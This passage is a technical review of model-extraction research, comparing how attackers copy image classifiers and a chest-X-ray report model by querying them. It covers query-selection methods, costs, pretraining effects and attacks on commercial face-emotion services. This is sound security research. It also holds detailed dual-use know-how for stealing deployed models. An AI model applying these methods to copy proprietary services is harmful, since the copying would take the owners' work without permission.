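| Five copies, averaged score | 81.9% | 48.6% | 62.8% | 38.8% |
| Five copies, averaged score + K-center | 81.6% | 49.7% | 68.2% | 45.9% |
| ResNet-34 member alone | 74.2% | 43.8% | 59.4% | 36.3% |
| EfficientNet-B2 member alone | 87.6% | 50.3% | 65.8% | 36.3% |

The five copies together beat random querying in most cases, but much of that lead probably came from stronger networks and from voting, and the selection of pictures may have contributed little. The random baseline appears to be a single ResNet-34. Compared with this baseline, the ResNet-34 trained on the selected pictures was 1.4 points worse on CIFAR-10 and between 0.4 and 2.5 points better on the other tasks. EfficientNet-B2, the most accurate of the five on ImageNet, did better alone on CIFAR-10 than all five together.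 An attacker could get some of the benefit of a stronger network by training EfficientNet-B2 on random pictures, and testing this would have shown how much the selection adds.

Jindal and colleagues object that EfficientNet-B2 is not a valid copy even though it is accurate. They altered CIFAR-10 test pictures to fool each copy and measured how often the pictures also fooled the victim. Pictures made with the ResNet-34 copy did so 97.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% for those made with the EfficientNet-B2 copy. Yet EfficientNet-B2 agreed with the victim on 87.1% of ordinary test pictures, and ResNet-34 agreed on 75.3%. So an attacker who wants to fool the victim has a reason to find out its architecture.

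After the query budget ran out, the researchers also trained the copies on unqueried pictures that all five copies labeled the same way with at least 90% confidence. For the copies chosen by votes, this raised scores by 2 points on CIFAR-100 and barely changed them on CIFAR-10, but lowered them by 2.2 points on objects and 2.5 on birds. Jindal and colleagues attribute the losses to the uneven spread of confident guesses across classes, which meant the copies trained mostly on classes they already recognized and became worse at recognizing others.

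They also report that the erasing method scored 14.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 43.0% for random pictures. Together with the results of Raj and colleagues, this makes it doubtful that the method works reliably on small pictures. However, the two papers share an author, so the poor results may have a common cause, such as the same settings.

### Marich: a large gain that depends on the copy

*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) passes the pool through three filters in each round. The first keeps the pictures about which the copy is most uncertain. The second groups these by how the copy's uncertainty would change if their pixels changed, and keeps a varied subset. The third finds the pictures already sent on which the copy matches the victim's label worst, and keeps the new candidates closest to them.

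Karmakar and Basu derive the method from the aim of extracting as much information as possible about the victim, but the derivation doesn't quite support the last filter. Their formula subtracts the mismatch between copy and victim, so maximising it would favour pictures on which the two already agree, whereas the filter selects those on which they disagree. Looking for disagreement is sensible, but the support for it comes from the experiments.

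In those experiments, the attacker sent 8,429 ImageNet pictures to a ResNet that was trained on CIFAR-10, had 91.8% accuracy, and returned only labels.

| Copy | Random | Best other strategy | Marich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 40.7% | 42.1% | 56.1% |
| Pretrained ResNet-18 | 70.5% | 70.7% | 71.7% |

Marich gained 15 points over random querying with the small network but only 1.2 with the pretrained one, which is about the size of the variation between runs. With random querying, switching from the small network to the pretrained one added 30 points, twice Marich's gain with the small network. The paper's main text covers only the small network, and the result for the pretrained one is in an appendix.

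Selection may help a weak copy more because the copy depends on the quality of the queried pictures to learn basic visual features, which a pretrained copy already has. This would also fit ActiveThief's large gains on clothing, where the copies started from random weights.

### MExMI: looking for the victim's training images

*MExMI* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2022) combines copying with membership inference, an attack that predicts whether a model trained on a particular picture. Models tend to be more confident about pictures from their training set, so an unusually confident prediction suggests that the model trained on that picture. MExMI first applies this test to the copy, which requires no queries, and removes from the pool the pictures that the victim probably didn't train on. It also needs soft answers from the victim, because it tests the answer to each query and gives likely training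 pictures more weight in the copy's loss.

The paper reports agreement of up to 94.07% with 16,000 queries, and gains of up to 11.14% over the best earlier attack. But in the standard CIFAR-10 experiment, the pool contained the victim's 50,000 training pictures and 100,000 from ImageNet. As with the Knockoff policy and its combined pool, much of the method's success comes from finding pictures that an attacker usually wouldn't have.

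Another of their experiments suggests that having the victim's exact training pictures matters little. They trained a victim on half of the CIFAR-10 training set and ran ActiveThief with different halves as the pool. The copy agreed with the victim 92.3% of the time when the pool was the half the victim had trained on, and 90.3% when it was the other half. MExMI's filter may therefore help mostly by separating CIFAR-10 pictures from ImageNet ones, rather than by identifying the victim's training pictures.

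### Better training instead of better selection

In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) focused mainly on how to train the copy. Their victims were ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks that returned full probabilities, and the copy was a ResNet-18. The attacker sent 100,000 ImageNet pictures, reduced to CIFAR size.

The first change is to soften the victim's answers with a very high temperature, 1,000. Zhu and colleagues present this as the first use of temperature in a copying attack, but Jagielski and colleagues had already softened returned probabilities the same way in 2019. At this temperature, the dog's (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes about (0.3336, 0.3334, 0.3330). The loss then no longer concentrates on the top class, and the copy has to match the differences between the victim's logits for all classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy improved with temperature up to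 about 10 and then levelled off.

Raising the temperature doesn't help an attacker who gets only labels, because (1, 0, 0) stays (1, 0, 0) at any temperature. Rounding could also interfere, because a probability rounded to zero stays at zero even if a higher temperature would have moved the true value close to the others. Orekondy and colleagues found that rounding barely hurt their copies, but they trained those copies at ordinary temperatures.

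The second change is to train the copy on small random crops at first and on full pictures only at the end, always using the victim's answer to the full picture as the target. This mainly saves time. On CIFAR-10 it shortened the run by 13% and hardly changed accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 72.3%.

A language model compares the names of ImageNet's categories with those of the victim's classes, and the attacker chooses more pictures from similar categories. This requires knowing what the victim's classes mean. Selecting pictures this way added only 0.37 points over choosing ImageNet pictures at random.

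| Attack on the ResNet-18 victims | Pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marich | 100,000 from ImageNet | 90.7% | 69.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100,000 from ImageNet | 94.4% | 72.3% |
| Victim | | 95.0% | 77.3% |

The clearest evidence that the new training works better comes from a test with pictures from the task itself. With 50,000 of them, ordinary Knockoff Nets training produced a CIFAR-10 copy with 91.6% accuracy, and the new training produced one with 95.5%. Both tests used the same kind of pictures and victim model, so the 3.9-point difference came from the training. Zhu and colleagues ran the older attacks themselves and had no particular reason to tune them, which may have widened the gap.

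### What the attacks cost

CIFAR-10 is the only victim task that almost all of these papers share. The table leaves out MExMI, whose main result measures agreement rather than accuracy. The simpler attack is random querying unless otherwise noted.

| Attack | Queries | Answer | Pool | Copy's accuracy | Simpler attack, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 250 | Soft | Victim's training images | 88.0% (0.92×) | 53.4%, queried pictures only |
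| Raj and colleagues, with K-center | 5,000 | Label | Not named | 74.9% | 65.9% |
| Karmakar and Basu, ResNet-18 | 8,429 | Label | ImageNet | 71.7% (0.78×) | 70.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 30,000 | Label | ImageNet | 80.5% (0.88×) | 74.4%, Knockoff Nets |
| Jindal and colleagues, five copies | 30,000 | Label | ImageNet | 82.9% (0.90×) | 75.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100,000 | Soft | ImageNet | 94.4% (0.99×) | About 94.0% |

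The attacks were tested under different conditions, so the accuracy column is not a fair ranking. The first attack had pictures of the right classes, and the last had both soft answers and the largest query budget. The two attacks with 30,000 queries come closest to a fair comparison because they share a pool, an answer type and a victim architecture, but one used a single network and the other used five. The last column is safer for comparisons, since each figure comes from the same paper as the result beside it. However, the random baselines of Wang's and Jindal's groups may not be equivalent. For birds, Knockoff Nets scored 28.0% in one paper and random selection scored 33.8% in the other, with the same number of queries and nearly identical victims. Measured against the higher figure, erasing without K-center gained 2.5 points instead of 8.3.

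All these budgets are small compared with that of DFME, an early method that generates its own pictures. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, DFME used 20 million queries to reach 40.6% on CIFAR-10.

Orekondy and colleagues quoted a price of $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries. At that price, 5,000 queries cost $5 to $10, 30,000 cost $30 to $60 and 100,000 cost $100 to $200. Using 5,000 queries instead of 100,000 would therefore save $95 to $190 but produce a worse copy.

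## What the reported success measures, 2023 to 2025

A copy that costs $100 in queries saves the attacker money only if making one without the victim would have cost more. Papers on copying usually claim or presume that the attacker saves the cost of both collecting and labelling images. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues find in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) that this is often untrue, because current attacks tacitly rely on the attacker already being able to get images from the same source as the victim's training data.

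Someone with unlabelled photographs of birds can pay people to name the species, or pay to query an existing classifier, and then train a network on the labelled photographs as usual. A victim classifier used this way is only a cheap source of labels, the "labeling oracle" of the title, and any other accurate source would work as well.

In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues openly assumed that a thief who wants the model for local use has unlabelled images. They thought this natural because the thief wants labels for those images.

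### How much the attacker's own images matter

Shafran and colleagues varied how much task data the attacker had, meaning images from the same source as the victim's training data. Their CIFAR-10 victim scored 95.54%. A copy made with a tenth of the task data scored 79.21%, or 0.83 times the victim's score, and a copy made with half of it scored 92.09%, or 0.96 times.

They also measured what unrelated queries added. The gain was as high as 50% for an attacker with 1% of the task data, but 1.4% for one with half the data. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because a copy already close to the victim has little room to improve. On CIFAR-10, the copy made with half the data was only 3.5 points below the victim.

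Shafran and colleagues also compared random queries with the adaptive Knockoff policy and concluded that access to task data matters far more than how the attacker chooses queries. This fits the original Knockoff results, where the policy's large gains depended on the query pool including the victim's own training images.

The experiments in *Attackers Can Do Better* give the labeller view some further support. The copies reproduced the victim's correct answers much better than its mistakes, as one would expect if they were mainly learning the task. This is only weak evidence about where the copies' knowledge came from, because two good classifiers will agree on most easy images however they were trained.

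### What the answers save

Cloud providers publish their prices for classifying images. Oracle gives the example of classifying one million images for $250, or $0.25 per 1,000. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* lists a more specialised service at $4.50 per 1,000 images, after a free 1,000 each month. For human labels, AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* says a customer can pay a crowd worker from $0.012 to $1.20 for one image-classification task. On its *Amazon Augmented AI* page, AWS recommends using several reviewers for each item, and it charges for each reviewer.

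The table gives the cost of labelling 60,000 images, the budget in Knockoff Nets.

| Source of labels | Price per image | Cost of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries at Oracle's price | $0.00025 | $15 |
| Queries at Google Cloud's price | $0.0045 after the first 1,000 | $265.50 |
| One crowd worker, lowest rate | $0.012 | $720 |
| Three crowd workers, lowest rate | $0.036 | $2,160 |
| One crowd worker, highest rate | $1.20 | $72,000 |

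Shafran and colleagues estimate that 60,000 human labels cost $2,000 to $2,400, about the same as three workers at the lowest rate. At that rate, an attacker who already has the images saves roughly $1,900 to $2,150 by querying a victim. That is most of the labeling cost, but a small sum for a company that wants to sell a classifier.

Comparing attacks at equal numbers of images also makes one that uses unrelated images look better than it is, because it usually needs more of them. In Knockoff Nets, the victim bird classifier was trained on only 6,000 photographs but was more accurate than the copy made with 60,000 ImageNet images. At the lowest rate, hiring three crowd workers to label 6,000 bird photographs would cost $216, which is within the price range of the 60,000 queries. If their labels were accurate, a classifier trained on them should be better than the copy.

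Labels bought for a cent a picture probably wouldn't be accurate, since few people who can tell 200 bird species apart would work at that rate. One worker at the highest rate would cost $7,200 and still might not be an expert. The saving therefore depends mostly on how much skill the labels require.

Shafran and colleagues name medical images as the exception. The eye-disease victim model in Knockoff Nets was trained on 34,100 retina scans. Labelling each scan once at the highest crowd rate would cost $40,920, and clinicians presumably charge more. Sending the same scans to a victim model would cost about $149 at Google Cloud's price, so a medical service could charge a hundred times as much and still be cheaper. Crowd labels may not be available at all, because AWS requires images sent to its public crowd workers to be free of personally identifiable information. An attacker with unlabelled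 scans, like the one who copied the gallbladder-cancer classifier using public ultrasound videos, can therefore save a lot of money even by using the victim model only to label images.

### What a free pretrained model contributes

An attacker can also download a pretrained network, which reduces the number of labels needed from any source. Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, sent 5,000 random ImageNet photographs to victims that returned only labels. For the copy, they used a ViT-L/16, a large network pretrained on 14 million images, and trained only its last layer. The table shows the results for victims built on ResNet-18, a much smaller pretrained network, also with only the last layer trained.

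| Task (classes) | Victim | Copy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 80.74% | 82.97% (1.03×) | 73.20% |
| Indoor scenes (67) | 54.70% | 36.87% (0.67×) | 40.22% |
| Objects (256) | 67.75% | 47.42% (0.70×) | 46.23% |

The CIFAR-10 copy was more accurate than its victim, although the two agreed on only 73.20% of the test images. They can't both have been right on more images than that, so the copy must have been right and the victim wrong on at least 9.8% of the test images, or about half of the victim's mistakes. Imitation alone is unlikely to correct so many mistakes, so the pretrained features probably account for many of the corrections.

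On a task this easy, someone with such a network may not need a victim model. The smallest CIFAR-10 attack by Jagielski and colleagues needed labels for only 250 task images, and three crowd workers paid the lowest rate would provide them for $9.

However, the victim's answers did affect the copy's accuracy in Raj and Varma's experiments. When they trained every layer of the ResNet-18 victim instead of only the last, its CIFAR-10 accuracy rose to 96.54%, and the copy's rose from 82.97% to 92.17%. They used the same pretrained network for the copy as before and again trained only its last layer, so the gain of about nine points most likely came from better answers. Good features and 5,000 labels were not enough to produce a close copy when there were 67 or 256 classes.

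### An attacker with nothing to label

The labeller argument applies better to an attacker who has unlabelled bird photos than to one who queries a bird classifier with unrelated images. Crowd workers couldn't usefully assign a photo of a kettle to one of 200 bird species, however much they were paid.

The attacker that Orekondy and colleagues describe has no task images to label, so it gets the definition of the task from the victim model, including the number of classes and the boundaries between them. This gives people who call the attack theft a good reply.

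One objection to using unrelated images is that an attacker who doesn't know what the classes mean has little use for the copy, while one who knows they are birds can find bird photos online. The case for unrelated images is therefore most convincing when task images are hard to get, as with private medical scans or a manufacturer's pictures of defective parts.

Zhu and colleagues wrote their attack partly in response to Shafran and colleagues. They accept that an attacker who has task images may save little by having the victim label them, but argue that copying is still a threat because it can work well without such images. Using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, their CIFAR-10 copy came closer to its victim than the one Shafran's group made with half of the task data. But half of CIFAR-10's training set is 25,000 images, so Zhu's group probably had many more answers to learn from.

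Zhu's attacker had some knowledge of the task. The attacker knew the class names, which helped little, and adjusted the copy's last layer using unlabelled test images, which added only 0.02 points. The overlap between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 is a more serious problem because it gave the attacker images close to those in the task. The 2021 Copycat attack on handwritten digits is a better example of copying without such images.

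Shafran and colleagues altered victims to answer falsely on unrelated images while still answering correctly on task images. This kind of experiment best separates the two views. The copy should become much worse if the answers to unrelated images teach it the task, but should lose little accuracy if the victim matters only as a labeller of task images.

The amount of task data an attacker has determines what the test can show. With half of the data, correct answers to unrelated images improved the copy by only 1.4%, so losing them can't matter much. The labeller view therefore describes an attacker with plenty of task images. In 2019, Atli and colleagues effectively ran the test for an attacker with no task images. They shuffled the victim's probabilities for every unrelated query, which made the copies far less accurate. The attacker still had the photographs and the pretrained network,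 so most of the copies' original accuracy on the task must have come from the victim's answers. The theft view therefore describes an attacker with no task images.

False answers withhold information, and a copy trained on them also learns errors. An attacker with some task images might therefore do better by discarding the unrelated ones. The test needs a third copy, trained on the task images alone, to separate any loss caused by missing information from loss caused by misleading answers.

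### Why the results can seldom be compared

Readers can't judge how much the victim model contributed to a copy without knowing which images and pretrained networks the attacker started with, and many papers omit this. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) collected 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of machine-learning models and analysed the 47 that attack image classifiers. Few of the 47 defined the attacker's knowledge explicitly, so the researchers inferred most of it from the experiments. Some papers tested a different attacker from the one they defined.

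The survey sorts attacks by three things:

- the attacker's images, which can come from the victim's own data source, from another source for the same task, from unrelated sources, or from no real source at all
- the victim's answers, which can be labels, probabilities or explanations of the prediction
- whether the copy has the same architecture as the victim

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 settings, and Oliynyk and colleagues consider comparisons fair only within the same setting. The most popular setting, with unrelated images, label-only answers and different architectures, contains at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the settings contain none.

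Papers in the same setting can differ in how much their query images overlap with the task. The survey counts a pool of images as unrelated if more than half of them are unrelated to the task, because some overlap is often unintentional and could also occur in a real attack. This category includes both the Copycat attack on handwritten digits and the Knockoff attack on 256 objects, where 42% of the classes had a counterpart in ImageNet.

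Images that fit the victim model's task but come from a different source than its training data are the least studied kind. *Attackers Can Do Better* found them in only 18% of 44 papers, and unrelated images in 49%. Yet for many tasks they are the easiest useful images to collect, and an attacker who has them is most clearly using the victim as a labeller.

The range of tasks is also narrow. CIFAR-10 appears in 38 of the 47 papers and CIFAR-100 in only eight. All but two of the papers use CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. A method that succeeds on ten classes may do much worse on 200, as the label-only attacks on bird classifiers did. Only seven papers state whether the victim started from pretrained weights, and only 18 state whether the copy did. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a better result came from a new attack or from a better starting point.

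Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, but Oliynyk and colleagues doubt that real attackers could always send so many. They cite a survey of deployed models in which the most common answer was that outsiders couldn't query the model at all, and the second most common was that they had unlimited access. Some models allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries. They also distinguish the query budget, which is a limit set from outside, from the number of queries an attack needs before the copy stops improving. Many papers report one as if it were the other.

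To address these gaps, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers state where the attacker's images come from, check them for overlap with the victim's data, and say which networks were pretrained and on what data. The query budget should include any queries used to check the copy during training. Papers should report the copy's agreement with the victim, the accuracy of both, and the number of queries relative to the size of the victim's training set. Each new component of an attack should be tested separately. They also ask researchers to test attacks against commercial services and current defences, release their code, and publish negative results.

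As baselines, they recommend earlier attacks that make the same assumptions. Comparing against these can show which attack is better, but not whether the attacker gained anything by querying a victim. Testing for that gain requires a model trained without the victim, using the same pretrained network and whatever labelled images the attacker could afford. The first Copycat paper included a similar baseline, a small model trained on correctly labelled task images. Setting a fair budget for such a baseline is difficult because nobody has a reliable estimate of what it costs to build a classifier from scratch. Oliynyk and colleagues list this cost as an open question.

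## Pretraining and architecture re-examined, 2023 to 2026

Most attack papers change the images, the copy's network and the training method together, so it's impossible to tell from their results how much each contributes. Since 2023 several groups have tried to separate these factors. Isolating the effect of pretraining is most important, because Oliynyk and colleagues consider it an overlooked part of what an attacker knows. The pretraining images may resemble the victim's training images, which would give the copy an advantage before the first query.

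### Matching the victim's pretraining

The most systematic of these studies is *Attackers Can Do Better*. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber trained three CIFAR-10 victim models that returned only labels, then made 180 copies of each. One victim was SimpleNet, a network with about 5 million parameters, trained from scratch to 91.76% accuracy. The other two were ResNet-34s, one trained from scratch (93.61%) and one pretrained on ImageNet (97.14%).

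The 180 copies covered every combination of three networks, three image pools, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing or altering the queries. The pools were CIFAR-10's own training images, a harder set called CINIC-10 with the same ten classes, and images generated by Stable Diffusion. None of the pools consisted of unrelated photographs, so these attackers had an easier task than the one in Knockoff Nets.

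Comparing the two ResNet-34 victims best isolates the effect of the victim's pretraining. The table shows how often copies agreed with each victim after 45,000 random queries.

| Copy | Images | Victim from scratch | Pretrained victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| SimpleNet, from scratch | CINIC-10 | 86.0% | 81.7% |
| SimpleNet, from scratch | Generated | 68.3% | 51.0% |
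| ResNet-34, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 96.8% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | CINIC-10 | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | Generated | 77.4% | 76.4% |

The SimpleNet copy agreed more with the victim trained from scratch in all 15 combinations of pool and budget. With natural images, the pretrained copies agreed more with the pretrained victim. Pretraining therefore doesn't make a victim easier or harder to copy in general, and an attacker does best by training the copy the way the owner trained the victim.

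The researchers conclude that training a victim from scratch doesn't protect it. With CINIC-10 images, a pretrained ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet reached 88.7% accuracy, or 0.97×. In 2019, Atli and colleagues found that pretrained copies of small victims trained from scratch reached between 0.59× and 0.76×, but their attacker had only ImageNet photographs. The newer result shows that the weakness disappears when the attacker has pictures of the right classes, but not what happens with unrelated ones. The mismatch reduced the accuracy of SimpleNet copies most with generated images, the pool from which copies learned least about CIFAR-10, so it may well matter more when the queries are far from the task.

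Pretraining the copy mainly reduced the number of queries needed. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a pretrained ResNet-18 copy agreed with the SimpleNet victim on 81.3% of test images, while a SimpleNet copy trained from scratch agreed on 50.4%. With 45,000 images, the figures were 91.7% and 90.6%. The study did not test a pretrained SimpleNet copy or a ResNet copy trained from scratch, so the gap at 1,000 images may come partly from the architecture.

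### The victim's accuracy

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber identify the victim's accuracy as a factor that earlier work had missed. When the copy had the victim's architecture and 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, agreement was 90.6%, 93.5% and 96.8% for the three victims, in the same order as their accuracy. The copies reproduced 95% to 98% of the victims' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes. If the victim's accuracy is $a$, and the copy reproduces a share $c$ of its correct answers and a share $m$ of its mistakes, then

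$$\text{agreement} = a\,c + (1 - a)\,m$$

For SimpleNet this gives 0.918 × 0.948 + 0.082 × 0.436, or about 0.906. As long as $c$ is larger than $m$, agreement rises with the victim's accuracy. Agreement can also exceed that accuracy, although the researchers describe it as a limit. Their pretrained ResNet-34 copy agreed with SimpleNet on 91.95% of images, slightly more than SimpleNet got right.

They also suspect that a copy reproduces more of the victim's mistakes when both started the same way. The lowest share, 21%, was for a pretrained copy of a victim trained from scratch. But their other results imply that the SimpleNet copy, which had no pretraining, reproduced about 44% of the pretrained victim's mistakes. A simpler explanation for the 21% is that the pretrained copy was more accurate than its victim (96.7% against 93.6%), so it correctly classified many images that the victim got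 wrong.

### The size of the copy

Earlier papers usually compared the copy's size with the victim's. *Attackers Can Do Better* recommends choosing the copy's size to suit the attacker's images instead. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 copies agreed with all three victims more than ResNet-34 copies did, by 0.9 to 3.8 points. With 45,000, ResNet-34 copies agreed more, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but they suggest that a larger network helps only with enough data. SimpleNet made the worst copies even of the SimpleNet victim, so matching the victim's architecture didn't make up for the lack of pretraining.

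Liang, Li and Pang (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, tested copies of different sizes without pretraining them. They copied commercial services that recognise emotions in faces, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. They queried the services with photographs of faces and received a score for every emotion. Among copies trained from scratch, GoogLeNet, DenseNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50 did about equally well, and only AlexNet, a design from 2012, was far behind. When four ResNets of different depth and width were compared, their agreement with the copied service varied by less than 0.6 points for Amazon and less than 0.2 for Face++.

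The training algorithm mattered more than the network. On one face dataset, a ResNet-50 copy agreed with Amazon's service on 56.1% of images when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and on 64.2% when trained with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. The researchers took the step sizes from earlier work, so tuning them might have narrowed the gap.

Pretraining improved the face copies only slightly, though it helped a lot in other experiments. The number of images may explain the difference, since pretraining should help less when the attacker has plenty of relevant images for each class. Liang and colleagues had about 12,000 photographs for seven emotions, or some 1,700 per class. Zhang and colleagues, whose copy trained from scratch did badly, had only 39 per class.

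### Commercial services from 2020 to 2023

Agreement varied much more between services than between copies. On the same face dataset, it was 63.5% for Amazon and about 84% for Microsoft. Liang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that Amazon distinguished eight emotions while the others distinguished seven. They couldn't test these explanations because they had no access to the services' models.

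The choice of face photographs also had a large effect. A copy of Amazon's service made with KDEF, a set of people posing exaggerated expressions, agreed with the service on 33.6% of the pictures in RAF-DB, a set of everyday faces. A copy made with a similarly sized set of everyday faces from FER+ reached 48.3%, and one made with RAF-DB itself reached 63.5%. Images of the right subject can therefore still work poorly as queries if they show only a narrow range of it.

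Methods that had saved many queries in the laboratory saved fewer here. Choosing pictures with K-center, one of ActiveThief's strategies, never raised agreement by more than a point and often lowered it. MixMatch, which also trains on unqueried pictures, raised agreement by about one point against Microsoft and six against Amazon. The researchers also replaced exact scores with five levels from "very unlikely" to "very likely", as Google's service does. This lowered agreement by an average of 1.7 points for Amazon and hardly affected Face++.

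To see how the services had changed, Liang and colleagues used HAPI, a collection of 1.76 million queries to commercial services and their answers from 2020 to 2022. HAPI contains only the highest score for each picture, so they divided the remaining probability equally among the other emotions. Between 2020 and 2021, agreement with Microsoft's service rose by 5.9 points on FER+. The service's own accuracy on those pictures rose by 3 points, and about 4% of its labels changed. On the other two face datasets, agreement rose by 1.1 and 0.4 points. Most of the other services hardly changed.

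The researchers attributed the rise to an improved model and found no sign that the companies had added defences. That fits the later finding that copies agree more often with more accurate victims. But the records contain only answers that the services gave, so an outsider can't rule out other kinds of defence, such as blocking suspicious accounts.

### Victims built on large public models

Companies can now build a classifier by downloading a foundation model and training only a new last layer. A foundation model is a large network pretrained on a large general dataset. Raj and Varma tested whether building a classifier this way makes it easier to copy. They compared victims built on ResNets, pretrained on 1.2 million images, with victims built on vision transformers (ViTs), pretrained on 14 million. A ViT divides a picture into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others.

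The attacker again had 5,000 labels and trained only the last layer of a ViT-L/16 copy. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the copy's agreement with a victim whose owner trained only the last layer, and the second is its agreement with a victim whose owner trained every layer.

| Victim's network | CIFAR-10 | Scenes (67 classes) | Objects (256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.2% / 90.9% | 40.2% / 41.3% | 46.2% / 44.6% |
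| ResNet-34 | 77.9% / 94.0% | 39.6% / 41.4% | 52.4% / 52.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.6% / 93.8% | 44.7% / 48.3% | 44.8% / 60.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 75.4% / 93.1% | 36.7% / 49.5% | 56.8% / 61.7% |
| ViT-S/16 | 82.3% / 94.0% | 49.7% / 56.0% | 54.2% / 62.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.1% / 91.1% | 46.8% / 54.0% | 54.7% / 57.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 94.3% / not tested | 60.5% / not tested | 62.9% / not tested |

Raj and Varma conclude that victims built on foundation models are more vulnerable to copying. The first figures mostly support this, especially on CIFAR-10. But when the owner trained every layer, these victims were no longer more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, only on scenes. On objects, copies agreed less with the ViT-B victim than with the ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 victims.

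The victims' accuracy probably explains much of the difference. With only the last layer trained, the ResNet victims scored 80% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and the ViT-L victim scored 97.6%. Judged by relative accuracy, which accounts for this gap, ViT-L was no easier to copy than ResNet-18. Its copies reached 0.97× on CIFAR-10, 0.68× on scenes and 0.67× on objects, compared with 1.03×, 0.67× and 0.70× for ResNet-18. An owner who switches to the better network gives the attacker a better copy mainly because the victim itself is more accurate.

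Raj and Varma's explanation is that a foundation model does nearly all the work of the classifier, leaving the attacker only a last layer to steal. There is a good mathematical reason to expect this when both sides use the same public network and leave its weights unchanged. If $h(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes for an image, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the last layer's weights and constant for class $i$, then

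$$\ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j) \cdot h(x) + (b_i - b_j)$$

The attacker can compute $h(x)$ for any picture, so each soft answer gives linear equations in the unknown weights. ViT-L/16 has 1,024 features, so exact probabilities for 1,025 pictures with independent features would in principle reveal everything that determines the victim's answers, as in the attack on logistic regression by Tramèr and colleagues. The pictures could show anything. Labels alone give much less information, but the attacker still has only one layer to learn.

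In practice, a copy that used the victim's network wasn't always the closest match. When victim and copy both used ResNet-18 with only the last layer trained, they agreed on 25.3% of the object pictures, while the ViT-L copy of the same victim reached 46.2%. For the ViT-S victim, a ViT-S copy agreed more often than the much larger ViT-L, with 61.2% against 54.2% on objects and 58.7% against 49.7% on scenes.

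Raj and Varma's plots suggest a possible reason. The ViTs' features already divided the CIFAR-10 pictures into well-separated clusters, while the ResNets' clusters overlapped. Many different borders can separate two distant clusters without changing any picture's label, so an attacker doesn't need to find the victim's exact border. When clusters overlap, small errors in the border change many labels. The plots reduce hundreds of features to two dimensions, which can distort the distances, so they illustrate this explanation but are weak evidence for it.

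A strong network also helped the attacker against an ordinary victim. Against the ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-10, a copy built on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, reached 77.1% agreement, compared with 64.5% for a ResNet-34 copy. Against the ViT-B victim on scenes, ResNet-34 reached 25.4% and ViT-L 46.8%. But ResNet-34 matched or beat the ViTs against some smaller victims on scenes and objects. The attacker trained every layer of the ResNet copies but only the last layer of the ViTs, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of architecture.

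### A victim that writes reports

Querying with unrelated photographs can also help copy a model that returns text. Zhuang (2025), in *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, attacked CheXagent, a vision-language model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The attacker sent it everyday pictures from CIFAR-100 and trained IDEFICS, a general vision-language model, on the reports it returned. On real X-rays, CheXagent scored 20.7 on a measure of how well a report's medical findings match a radiologist's. IDEFICS scored 0.7 before the attack and 12.5 after it, which is 0.60× CheXagent's score.

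CheXagent's reports on the everyday pictures tended to be repetitive and mention no disease. Zhuang's own method slightly changes the pictures to get more varied reports. After such changes, CheXagent reported an enlarged heart and low lung volumes for a picture of a mushroom. The method raised the copy's score to 15.6, or 0.75×, while the copy learned nothing from random noise.

### Generated or natural images

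Generated images don't generally outperform natural ones as queries. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a ResNet-18 copy of the pretrained victim reached 91.4% accuracy with 45,000 CINIC-10 pictures and 73.8% with the same number from Stable Diffusion. The natural pictures were better for every victim and budget, but they showed the victim's classes. Generated images can do better when the natural ones don't show those classes. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a real image and uses the victim's outputs to improve the text prompts for an image generator. Against a classifier of satellite images, this method beat Knockoff Nets with CIFAR-10 pictures. CIFAR-10 is a narrow pool for copying such a classifier, so the result doesn't show whether Stealix would also beat Knockoff Nets with a varied pool such as ImageNet.

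### The early findings on architecture

Orekondy and colleagues advised attackers not to spend effort on finding out the victim's architecture. That advice still holds for an attacker who wants an accurate copy. The main exception is when the victim is a good public network with an added last layer, because using the same network for the copy can raise agreement by several points. The early finding that AlexNet makes poor copies also still holds, including for attacks on commercial services.

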